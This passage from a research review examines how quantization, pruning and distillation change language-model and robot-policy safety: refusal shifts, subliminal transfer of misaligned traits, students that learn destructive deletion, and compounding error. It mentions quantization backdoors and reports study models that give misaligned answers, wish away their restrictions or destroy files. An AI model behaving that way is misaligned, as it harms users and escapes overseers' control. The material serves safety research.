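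The quantized Llama's refusals of harmless requests worded like jailbreaks rose from 9.5% to 15.2%, so it had not become better at recognising harm. It refused plain harmless requests about as often as before. Kaya did not plan this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Qwen3-4B's refusals of the same jailbreak-like harmless requests fell from 21.0% to 12.4%.

### Is it the size of the error or its pattern?

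Rounding adds a small error to each weight. Kaya tested whether any error of the same size would have the same effect by adding different errors to the original models:

- The shuffled versions rearranged the real rounding errors within groups of 64 weights.
- The random versions used normally distributed noise of the same overall size in each row of weights.
- The mirrored version reversed every error, so where rounding had raised a weight by 0.01, this version lowered it by 0.01.
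- The scaled versions used half or twice the real error.

The table gives the resulting shift in compliance, in percentage points, for each model on the test where its 4-bit build had changed.

| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, stress test | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real error | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
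| Mirrored | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Average of the six shuffled and random versions | +0.4 | −1.1 |

If these models were simply sensitive to any disturbance, the shuffled and random versions would have moved each one in the same direction as real rounding. Instead, their effects roughly cancelled. A simple approximation accounts for most of the table. Let eᵢ be the error in weight i, and gᵢ the rate at which compliance rises as that weight increases. For small errors,

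change in compliance ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ eᵢ

Reversing every error reverses the sum, and halving every error halves it. Rearranging the errors can make the sum positive or negative, and these sums average near zero. The results don't fit this perfectly, because the two mirrored versions had weaker effects than the real errors. Neither effect differed reliably from zero, though each differed clearly from that of the real errors.

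Doubling the real error produced a larger shift, so size still matters. Three of the six shuffled and random versions also moved Llama by 6 points or more. The experiment therefore shows that the size of an error does not determine whether a model becomes more or less compliant. In both models the real error had a larger effect than any of the six alternatives, but six are too few to show that real rounding is unusually disruptive.

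Two 4-bit builds of the same model can behave differently because each quantization method produces its own pattern of errors. In Kaya's tests, AWQ reproduced Qwen2.5-3B's increase in refusals but not Llama-3.2-3B's decrease, and Q4_K_M changed neither model's refusal rate. Kadadekar, using different software and prompts, found that AWQ lowered Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate by 23 points. Attackers can also design rounding errors so that a model behaves well at full precision and badly once quantized.

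Standard checks would have missed some of these changes. Adding half the real error to Llama-3.2-3B worsened its predictions of harmless text by only 0.005 nats per token but lowered its compliance by 5.8 points. Measuring activations along the refusal direction didn't identify the changed builds either. The real errors shifted both models' activations in the expected direction, but so did some errors that left behaviour unchanged.

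Kaya's results cover three small models and replies of at most 128 tokens, and one person did all the hand labelling. The results are strong evidence that a 4-bit build can increase or decrease refusals, but they are not strong evidence of how often this happens.

### Pruning for speed

Removing whole layers does more obvious damage. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. The share of unsafe prompts that the models refused fell from 66–97% to 29–51%. The pruned models also lost nearly all their ability to solve mathematics problems or call software tools. The study did not check whether their answers to unsafe prompts were harmful, and models this badly damaged may often fail to give useful help.

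Retraining restored much of what the models had lost, but the effect on refusal depended on the training data. The original Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. After retraining on a mixture that included refusals, the pruned model again refused more than half of the harmless prompts. After retraining on a mixture without refusals, it refused only 6% of harmless prompts but also only 50% of unsafe ones. The two retrained models scored nearly the same on a measure that averages correct refusals and correct answers, so Dhoka and colleagues recommend reporting both rates.

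Pruning causes a smaller loss of refusals when it protects the parts of the network that matter for refusal. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) compares two ways of pruning 30% of Llama-2-7B-Chat. After ordinary pruning, the model accepted 35.3% of the prompts it should have refused, compared with 21.6% when the pruning preserved components linked to safe behaviour.

### Pruning for safety

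Pruning can also make a model safer if it removes the right weights. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) used an adapted version of the Wanda pruning method to score weights on unsafe and safe replies, then compared the scores to find weights that contribute more to the unsafe ones. They removed about 3% of the weights in stages, recalculating the scores as they went.

The table shows the results for four models. Utility is a score for the quality of ordinary conversation.

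| Model | Unsafe replies | Harmless prompts refused | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 22.8% → 1.2% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 20.7% → 3.8% | 21.0% → 41.0% | 8.13 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo, 12B | 24.2% → 4.3% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small, 23B | 15.8% → 3.8% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |

Si and colleagues describe the loss of utility as minimal, but the smallest model refused twice as many harmless prompts as it had before pruning. This kind of pruning also changes behaviour without making the policy noticeably faster. Mistral-7B's measured inference time went from 70.4 to 69.9 milliseconds. Choosing carefully which weights to remove made a great difference. When the researchers removed 3% of the weights evenly across the network in a single step, 11.2% of replies were still unsafe and utility fell to 2.70.

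Far smaller changes can have a large effect. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) set 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights to zero, which is 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model. Harmful output fell sharply under several kinds of attack, while the model kept most of its general abilities. Removing a similar number of random weights did not have this effect.

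The pruned models became more cautious here too, refusing more harmless questions about financial advice, for example. Their ability to follow instructions declined most. They could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks. Further training on harmful examples largely restored the harmful output, so pruning had blocked the behaviour without erasing the knowledge behind it.

If refusal depends so heavily on a few weights, training might make it more robust by spreading it across more of the network. During training, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko gradually removed the neurons most important for safety while teaching the model to refuse without them. In tests on four models, this reduced the success of some attacks by up to 90% and largely preserved general ability.

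## Does a distilled student inherit its teacher's safety behaviour?

A distilled student refuses harmful requests only if its own earlier training or its teacher's outputs taught it to. In experiments, some students became less likely to refuse them after distillation, even though their teachers were safe, and others picked up a teacher's harmful tendencies from data that looked harmless.

### Refusals lost on harmless data

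In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three chat models with 2 to 3 billion parameters from larger models of the same families. They used Dolly-15k, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. All three students had learned to refuse harmful requests before distillation.

The researchers also varied the chat template, the markers that indicate where each speaker's turn begins and ends. They trained each student once with the template and once on plain text, then tested every student with the template, as in normal use. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests in two tests that got a harmful reply.

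| Student | Test | Before distillation | Distilled on plain text | Distilled with template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 |

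Much of the damage to safety would have happened without a teacher. Training on the dataset's own answers, with the template, raised Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate to 53.2% and Qwen's HarmBench rate to 31.9%, slightly more than distillation did. Llama's HarmBench rate, however, was higher after distillation (39.8%) than after ordinary training (22.5%).

Budathoki and colleagues suggest distilling on plain text and using the template only in deployment. This protects refusal mainly in the standard test's format. Without the template, students distilled on plain text complied with 41 to 58% of harmful SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 20 to 45% before distillation. These students also improved less at following instructions.

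Most of the damage disappeared when teacher and student used different formats. Llama's HarmBench rate was 39.8% when both used the template, 13.4% when only the student did and 11.4% when only the teacher did. The study names the student's template as the main cause, but these figures suggest that using the template for both models matters more. Students may also learn less from a teacher given the text in another format.

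### Safe answers that made students less safe

The obvious remedy of adding refusals to the training data can make a student less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three smaller chat models on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. They then tested the models on 3,150 other harmful prompts, also in ten languages. The teacher, o1-mini, gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test prompts. The table gives the students' percentages.

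| Student | Before distillation | Trained on all answers | Trained on simple refusals only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

Llama's small increase could easily be chance, but the increases for Gemma and Qwen persisted across repeated runs. The most likely cause is the one-third of o1-mini's answers that were not simple refusals. In these, the teacher engaged carefully with a sensitive subject, such as a disputed historical event or an unsafe role-play. A student that copies such answers may learn to engage with sensitive subjects without learning where to stop.

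Removing them made two of the three students safer than before distillation. However, a student trained only on refusals might also refuse harmless requests, which a test with only harmful prompts can't detect. All three students also lost between 4.6 and 7.8 percentage points on grade-school mathematics, so some general forgetting probably contributed to the loss of safety.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

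A student can also acquire a trait that never appears in its training data. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a teacher that preferred owls wrote sequences of whole numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls. The same procedure transferred misaligned and unsafe behaviour.

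Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start from the same weights as their teachers. As Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, summarise it, one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student toward the teacher, whatever the data are about. The core of the argument, written here for a squared-error loss, has four steps:

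1. Teacher and student both start at weights θ₀. Training gives the teacher a trait by moving its weights a small distance, Δ_T.
2. On an unrelated input, the move changes the teacher's outputs by about JΔ_T. The matrix J holds the rate at which each output changes with each weight at θ₀.
3. The student's outputs still lack this change. One training step of size η toward the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights by Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T.
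4. The overlap between the two moves is Δ_T · Δ_S = η‖JΔ_T‖², which is never negative.

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction unless the teacher's training left its outputs on that input unchanged. If the teacher acquired the trait in one gradient step, Δ_T is the direction that strengthens the trait fastest, so any movement in that direction strengthens the trait in the student too. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) adds that the effect vanishes in this case if learning from the teacher's training example does not affect the network's internal features for the student's example.

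For example, a toy network has two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. The strength of the trait is a + b, and an unrelated output is 2a − b. Training raises both of the teacher's weights to 0.1, so its trait is 0.2 and its unrelated output is 0.1. A student that takes one small step (η = 0.2) toward that unrelated output moves to a = 0.04 and b = −0.02. Although b moves away from the teacher's value, the student's trait rises to 0.02. If the student's unrelated output were a − 2b instead, the same step would lower its trait to −0.02. Shared starting weights prevent this mismatch because they give teacher and student the same J.

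### From one step to many

The theorem covers a single small step, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps need not stay aligned once the teacher has moved far from the starting point. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested a full training run. Their teacher was a small network that learned to classify handwritten digits with ten of its outputs and had three extra outputs with no meaning. A student with the same starting weights as the teacher then learned to match only the three extra outputs, on images of random noise.

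The student never saw a digit during training, yet it classified an average of 55% of test digits correctly over 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing. The gradient that trained the student was nearly at right angles to the gradient for digit recognition, but on 78% of steps it also pointed toward better recognition. When the researchers removed the part of each step that helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10%, though the student matched the teacher's spare outputs just as well. A small but persistent alignment between the two gradients was therefore enough to transfer the skill.

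The gradient argument doesn't directly cover a teacher that gets its trait from a hidden instruction, because the teacher's weights never change. Liu and colleagues offer a related explanation. For each response, they take its log probability under the hidden instruction and subtract its average log probability under neutral instructions. Averaged over the teacher's responses, this difference equals a KL divergence, so it is positive whenever the instruction changes the teacher's output at all. Even a list of numbers therefore contains slight statistical evidence of the instruction.

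Any one response provides only weak evidence. Its gap correlated at just 0.05 to 0.27 with the student's movement toward the trait after one training step. When the researchers sorted responses by gap and trained ten students on different groups, the correlation after 200 steps was 0.77 to 0.85.

### Stronger traits and more data

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a teacher's loss of refusal passes to its student. They weakened refusal in two teachers by subtracting the refusal direction from their activations, collected the teachers' replies to up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and trained students based on the same model as their teacher on those replies. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests that got an unsafe answer.

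| Strength of the change | Llama-2-7B teacher | Llama-2-7B student | Qwen2.5-7B teacher | Qwen2.5-7B student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

Qwen's students became steadily less safe as the teacher did, while Llama's students barely changed until the teacher had lost nearly all its refusals. König and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's stronger safety training, but two models are too few to confirm this.

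The amount of training data also affects how much unsafe behaviour a student inherits. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher to be evil and had it generate training data made up only of numbers. Language models judged 10.7% of the student's answers unsafe after 10,000 examples, 23.0% after 20,000 and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for a student of an ordinary teacher. Human judges gave slightly higher figures. When asked for a wish, one student answered that it would eliminate the laws restricting it.

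In separate experiments on preferences for animals and plants, transfer increased with the number of different examples even when the total amount of training stayed fixed. A small pilot can therefore miss a trait or misidentify it. With 1,000 examples, the student's preference for the teacher's favourite animal increased more than its preference for any other animal in only 2 of 16 cases, and a teacher that preferred tigers could produce a student that preferred lions. With 40,000 examples, the preference for the teacher's favourite increased most in 14 of 16 cases.

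Students distilled from the evil teacher were about as likely as before to begin a reply to a harmful request with a refusal phrase. But their open-ended judgments had changed, so a test that only counted refusals would have missed the problem.

### Teachers from other model families

Transfer between different models is much weaker. Liu and colleagues generated number sequences with Qwen, Llama and Gemma models and trained students from all three families on each set. When the teacher had a malicious instruction and the student was the same model, the student gave misaligned answers 45.2% of the time for Qwen, 8.2% for Gemma and 0.8% for Llama. In the six pairings of different models, the average rate never exceeded 0.9%. Preference for owls was 7 to 29% when the teacher and student were the same model and 1 to 2% when they were different.

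Choosing a student from a different model family does not reliably prevent it from inheriting the teacher's traits. Dong and colleagues told a Qwen teacher that it was GPT and removed every model name from its output. After training on 100,000 examples, a Gemma student ranked GPT as its most likely identity. The effect is noisier in cross-family students because they also pick up ordinary differences between the two models. The researchers had to subtract these differences by training a second student on data from a teacher that had not been told it was GPT.

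### Agents that learn to delete

The same kind of transfer occurs in agents. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 150 tasks where deleting something was the right response. This teacher generated 400 plans for safe tasks, such as reading files or producing reports. A filter discarded every plan that contained the name of a destructive tool or a word such as "remove" or "clean", and a student based on the same Llama model learned from the rest.

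The researchers then gave the student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file. Its first action was destructive 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The rate varied widely across three training runs, at 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%.

Part of this effect comes from the style of the teacher's plans, which a student can copy. The plans were short and usually committed to one action immediately. To measure this, the researchers trained another teacher on the same 150 tasks with every destructive action replaced by a reversible one. Its student chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of trials. In a longer test, where agents could investigate before acting and their actions took effect, the deletion teacher's student permanently destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 11.2% for the second teacher's student and 6.4% for the original model.

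A further check of the training data did not reduce transfer. A language model audited 1,200 generated plans and found only one to remove. The surviving plans used milder actions than the comparison teacher's, so direct imitation should have made the student more cautious. Dang and colleagues suggest that the filtering itself might introduce the signal. The filter discarded between 39% and 84% of the deletion teacher's plans and almost none of the other teacher's, so which tasks survived could reveal something about the teacher. But transfer also occurred in larger models for which the filter kept most of the data. When a task explicitly forbade destruction, nearly all groups of students still broke the rule no more than 3% of the time.

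### When the student writes the text

In on-policy distillation, the student never trains on the teacher's writing, which might seem safer. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, using teachers that had learned to give harmful responses in one narrow area, such as medical advice. The students started from the same aligned model as their teachers and trained on harmless prompts. The original Llama-3.1-8B model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, and the teachers trained from it did so 83.3% of the time. The table shows the students' average rates of misaligned answers.

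| Training method | Broad mix of prompts | Mathematics problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher's text | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| Student's text, scored by the teacher (on-policy) | 67.2 | 24.5 |
| Teacher's text with its full probabilities | 71.5 | 31.8 |

When the prompts were broad, on-policy distillation transferred more misalignment than training on the teacher's text. Removing the student's misaligned answers before each update made no difference. Even when the student's sampled text is harmless, the teacher can score a harmful wording above a harmless one, so broad prompts provide many chances for the teacher to influence related behaviour. Mathematics prompts provide far fewer, so the misalignment rates of around 25% in students trained on them are more surprising.

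Distillation also allows one model to teach on text written by another, so the teacher's effect can be separated from the data's. Askin and colleagues used two 14-billion-parameter models, one misaligned on medical tutoring and the other on sports summaries. When the medical model taught on text written by the sports model, the student gave misaligned answers to 61.5% of medical tutoring prompts. When the sports model taught on text written by the medical model, that rate was 5.0%. The teacher determined the domain in which the student misbehaved, though the choice of prompts had a large effect on how much it did so.

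Good behaviour passed on in the same way. With all three methods, aligned teachers brought misaligned students back to nearly their original rates. This worked better than using misaligned teachers to misalign students, possibly because the models had received extensive safety training before the researchers misaligned them.

### Abilities that stay behind

A student with random starting weights has no such connection to its teacher, and can learn from it without inheriting abilities that the teacher still has in a suppressed form. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) studied this in models trained to suppress an unwanted ability, a process called unlearning. Unlearned models often recover the ability after a little further training, which suggests that their weights still contain most of it.

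The researchers trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean and then tried to remove its Korean. Their ideal target was a model of the same design trained only on English. They trained two students to match its outputs on both languages, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. The KL divergence fell to nearly zero for both. When the researchers then trained the students on Korean, the one that started from the bilingual weights learned it quickly, while the other learned about as slowly as the English-only model. Two models can therefore have almost the same outputs but differ greatly in which abilities a little training can restore.

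Lee and colleagues next used three standard unlearning methods to suppress Korean in one set of experiments and multiplication and division in another. Distilling the suppressed models into randomly initialised students made the abilities harder to restore in every case. The benefit was smaller for one method on arithmetic, where that method had left the teacher with more of the unwanted ability and less of the wanted one. Starting the student from a partly scrambled copy of the teacher takes less computation. At its strongest setting, this version was as robust as retraining from scratch on filtered data, with 60 to 80% of the computation.

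The same process should also fail to transfer useful safety behaviour, although Lee and colleagues did not test this. A student that starts from random weights and is distilled only on programming tasks sees no examples of refusing a request for a weapon. It could match its teacher almost perfectly on programming and still lack the teacher's refusals. A student that starts as a chat model already refuses some requests, but the experiments with Dolly-15k show that training on harmless data can weaken this behaviour too.

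### What decides inheritance

The training data influence the student most directly, because it learns the behaviour in them, including a safe teacher's riskier answers. A student that starts from the same weights as its teacher can also acquire behaviour, good or bad, that the data don't show. This may help explain why aligned teachers restored safety in Askin and colleagues' experiments but did not preserve it in the experiments with Dolly-15k, where teacher and student differed in size and so could not share starting weights.

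The training method determines whether the hidden route works. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found transfer in three chat models trained with LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains small added matrices. Training all the weights produced no transfer. Plain gradient descent didn't either, although it fitted the data about as well as Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. This is compatible with the theorem, which gives the direction of a step but not the size of its effect. The loss of safety from o1-mini's answers, however, didn't depend on LoRA. The Gemma student gave unsafe answers 19.8% of the time with all weights trained and 21.6% with LoRA.

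Rewriting the data is an uncertain defence. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal, while Askin and colleagues cite others in which the signal survived paraphrasing. Penalising a student for moving toward a known trait is more effective. Liu and colleagues used this method to reduce a Qwen student's misaligned answers from 29.5% to 6.4%, with almost no loss on the main task.

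A trait is harder to detect when nobody has thought to look for it. Egan and colleagues train the same base model on several unrelated datasets from one teacher and look for the change in weights that is most consistent across them. A trait that the teacher passes on through every dataset should produce a consistent change, while the skills learned vary with the task. The method recovered animal preferences without the researchers specifying them in advance, though it would miss a trait that passed through only some of the datasets. In Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, a hidden trait transferred more readily than the tendency to conceal it, so questioning a student may reveal the trait more easily than questioning its teacher.

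## How do small mismatches add up when a policy acts many times?

A robot that tidies a table makes hundreds of decisions in a row, and each one changes the situation in which it makes the next. Suppose that a copy agrees with its reference on 99.9% of steps and that disagreements are independent. The chance that it completes 500 steps without a single disagreement is

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

If disagreements are independent across steps, a copy that agrees with the reference on 99% of steps has only a 0.7% chance of matching it throughout a run of about 500 steps. For a 95% chance of no disagreement, the copy could differ on only about one step in 10,000. Many disagreements happen where two options were nearly tied, so a different choice isn't always worse. The harm from a deviation depends largely on whether the copy can recover from it.

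### Situations the reference never reached

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) studies this problem in two video games. In a racing game, a human steered a kart around a track floating in space, and a simple linear controller learned to copy the steering from the screen image. Recording more of the human's laps did not reduce the number of falls. The laps were nearly all alike, and the controller learned little from them about how to recover from its own mistakes.

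In Super Mario Bros., the reference was a near-optimal planner with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The imitator sometimes ended up right against one, a situation that never appeared in the recordings, and stayed stuck. This is an example of *compounding error*, in which one mistake leads the imitator into unfamiliar situations where it makes more mistakes.

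The damage has an upper limit. Suppose that a task has T steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the reference always takes the same action in the same situation. Let ε be the imitator's average error rate, meaning how often it would choose differently from the reference in the situations that the reference reaches. The argument has three steps:

1. Start both policies in the same situation, with the same chance events. They stay together until their first disagreement.
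2. The probability that the first disagreement comes at step t is at most εₜ, the imitator's error rate at that step on the reference's path.
3. From then on, ε gives no information about the imitator's choices. In the worst case, each of the T − t + 1 steps from t onwards costs 1 more than it would have cost the reference.

With J for the expected total cost, this gives

J(imitator) − J(reference) ≤ Σₜ εₜ(T − t + 1) ≤ T Σₜ εₜ = T²ε

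For 500 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the bound is 250, which is half the highest possible cost.

Some tasks behave this badly. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which an imitator predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. In a simple version, the correct digit is always 1. The imitator copies its own last digit, but at each step it has a 0.1% chance of switching between 1 and 0. After one slip, every later digit is wrong until a second slip reverses it. Kääriäinen's formula gives an average of about 92 wrong digits out of 500, compared with 0.5 if someone corrected the sequence after every step.

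### Learning to recover

Ross and colleagues reduce this growth by training the imitator in situations that it reaches itself. Their method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works in rounds:

1. Record the reference doing the task, and train an imitator on the recording.
2. Let the imitator act, and ask the reference which action it would have taken in each situation that comes up.
3. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new imitator.
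4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep whichever imitator does best in a validation test.

The bound for such an imitator is linear in the number of steps. Let ε now be the imitator's error rate in the situations it reaches itself. The bound also assumes that the reference can recover from a mistake, so if the imitator makes one wrong choice and the reference then takes over, the total cost rises by at most u.

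Now imagine a series of runs in which the imitator acts for the first t steps and the reference acts for the rest. At t = 0 the reference does everything, and at t = T the imitator does. Raising t by one changes who acts at a single step, so it adds at most u times the chance that the two policies disagree there. Adding up all T changes gives

J(imitator) − J(reference) ≤ u Σₜ εₜ = uTε

With 500 steps, an error rate of 0.1% and u = 5, the bound is 2.5 instead of 250. But if one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, as when a robot drops a glass, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

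After enough rounds, DAgger is guaranteed to produce at least one imitator that stays close to this bound. The proof assumes a strongly convex training loss. Here ε is the error of the best single policy on all the situations collected, so it stays high if no available policy can learn to recover from mistakes.

After 15 rounds of training in the racing game, DAgger produced a controller that never fell off the track. On-policy distillation uses the same idea. DAgger needs a reference that can answer in any situation, and a setting where a half-trained imitator can make mistakes safely.

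### When longer tasks need no extra data

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that plain copying can avoid the penalty for long tasks. They study training that maximises the probability of the recorded actions, which is also how language models learn to predict text. Their analysis considers whole episodes, so let ρ be the chance that the imitator and the reference disagree at least once in an episode. The two policies follow the same path until they first disagree, so ρ is the same whichever of them is acting. If an episode's total reward lies between 0 and R, the imitator's average reward is at most Rρ below the reference's.

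For n recorded episodes and a set Π of candidate policies that includes the reference, the loss is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/n

The number of recorded episodes needed does not depend on how long each episode is. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, about 14,000 episodes are enough to keep the loss below 1% of R, whether an episode has 50 steps or 5,000. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer episodes did not make the imitators worse.

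This result limits how often a policy trained on enough recordings will disagree. The quadratic bound still holds for a copy with a given error rate. A quantized model that changes 0.1% of its choices has a 39% chance of deviating at least once within 500 steps, if the changes are independent.

The result also requires the policy to use the same weights at every step, as transformers do. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, R grows with the length of the task, and so does the loss. If the reference makes random choices, the loss generally falls more slowly as recordings accumulate, in proportion to 1/√n.

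When a copy is designed to use less computation than the reference, the condition most likely to fail is that some candidate policy can match the reference exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study the case where none can in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, and give the distillation of a powerful teacher into a weaker student as an example. They measure mismatch over whole sequences with the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. Ordinary next-token training can then produce a student whose mismatch is larger than the best available student's by a factor that grows with sequence length. They prove that no training objective that adds up a loss for each step can avoid this, even if the student learns from its own attempts as in DAgger. Other methods can avoid it in principle, but they take too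 much computation to be practical.

This problem is harder for robots because their actions are continuous quantities, such as joint angles, and a copy is nearly always slightly off. In an unstable system, an error that grows by 5% per step is more than 11 times as large after 50 steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially even in stable, smooth systems if the imitator is a simple, smooth policy. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two remedies. One is to predict several actions at a time and carry them out before observing again, and the other is to include exploratory data in the training set.

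### Robot policies that stop working when pruned

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, and outputs robot movements. In *Don't Run with Scissors*, Jabbour, Kim and colleagues (2025) pruned two such models: OpenVLA, which controls a robot arm, and NaVILA, which guides legged robots through buildings. They removed two of every four neighbouring weights, a pattern that modern graphics chips can process faster. An episode counted as unsafe if, for example, the robot collided with something or an arm exceeded its joint limits.

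| Policy | Pruning method | Tasks completed | Unsafe episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA | none | 85.2% | 33.4% |
| OpenVLA | magnitude | 0% | 46.4% |
| OpenVLA | Wanda | 0% | 51.6% |
| NaVILA | none | 43.0% | 23.0% |
| NaVILA | magnitude | 0% | 100% |
| NaVILA | Wanda | 0% | 46.0% |

A chat model that loses its abilities may also become less able to help with harmful requests, but a robot that loses its abilities keeps moving. The pruned navigation robots often went into different rooms, and pruning with Wanda increased their average path from 11.7 to 17.6 metres. Jabbour and colleagues pruned a policy that had put an apple in a bin in 90% of trials on a real humanoid robot. The pruned policy failed all ten trials, and nine of them were unsafe, with the robot hitting the table and its own body.

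Language models usually still work after the same pruning. In earlier tests, the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fell by 7% with magnitude pruning and 3% with Wanda. Jabbour and colleagues propose that robot policies are more fragile because of how their weights store information. A weight matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. In the language and vision-language models they examined, a few patterns were much stronger than the rest, so removing small weights mostly affected the weak ones. In OpenVLA the strengths were more even, so the same pruning removed useful information.

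This explanation is plausible but rests on a comparison of three models. Compounding error is another possible explanation, because a mistake on a benchmark of separate questions doesn't affect later answers. If a task takes 100 steps and pruning gives each step a 1% chance of ruining it, the success rate falls to 37%, while accuracy on separate steps falls by only one percentage point.

Results from token pruning, a milder method that keeps all the weights but discards some of the image patches, partly fit this account. In *ACTPRUNE*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared several pruning methods on OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of OpenVLA, using the LIBERO benchmark of simulated household tasks. With one earlier method that kept half the patches, the robot put a single object in a basket 98.4% of the time, slightly more often than with the unpruned model. On LIBERO-Long, where a task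 might be to put two objects in the basket, success fell from 92.6% to 48.0%. Two independent placements at 98.4% each would both succeed about 97% of the time, so the number of placements alone doesn't explain the fall. The robot may have reached unfamiliar positions after the first placement, but the longer tasks may also need more visual detail.

Better choices of patches avoid most of the loss. Moon and colleagues used the robot's previous movement to predict which parts of the image would change. Keeping a quarter of the patches made OpenVLA-OFT 1.61 times as fast and lowered average success only from 96.5% to 96.1%. *SAFE-Pruner* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) predicts which patches the later layers will need, and reports speedups of up to 1.89 times with a loss of less than 1.5%. However, the speedup depends on the policy. The method of Moon and colleagues also discarded three quarters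 of the patches on π0.5, but made it only 1.03 times as fast.

### Putting back what pruning removed

Jabbour and colleagues also found a way to repair a pruned policy without retraining it. They subtract each layer's pruned weights from its original weights and keep only the r strongest patterns in the difference:

W_original − W_pruned ≈ ABᵀ

A and B are narrow matrices with r columns each. For an input x, the repaired layer computes

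W_pruned x + A(Bᵀx)

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the correction increases the number of weights by about 10% at r = 200 and 24% at r = 500.

At r = 500, NaVILA completed 44% of its tasks, about the same as before pruning, with slightly fewer unsafe episodes. Robot arms recovered less. Averaged over two models and four groups of tasks, their success rate rose from 3.6% to 40.4%, but on the long tasks it rose from zero to only 13.3%. Safety recovered much more than ability, with the excess of unsafe episodes over the original models falling from 13.6 to 1.5 percentage points.

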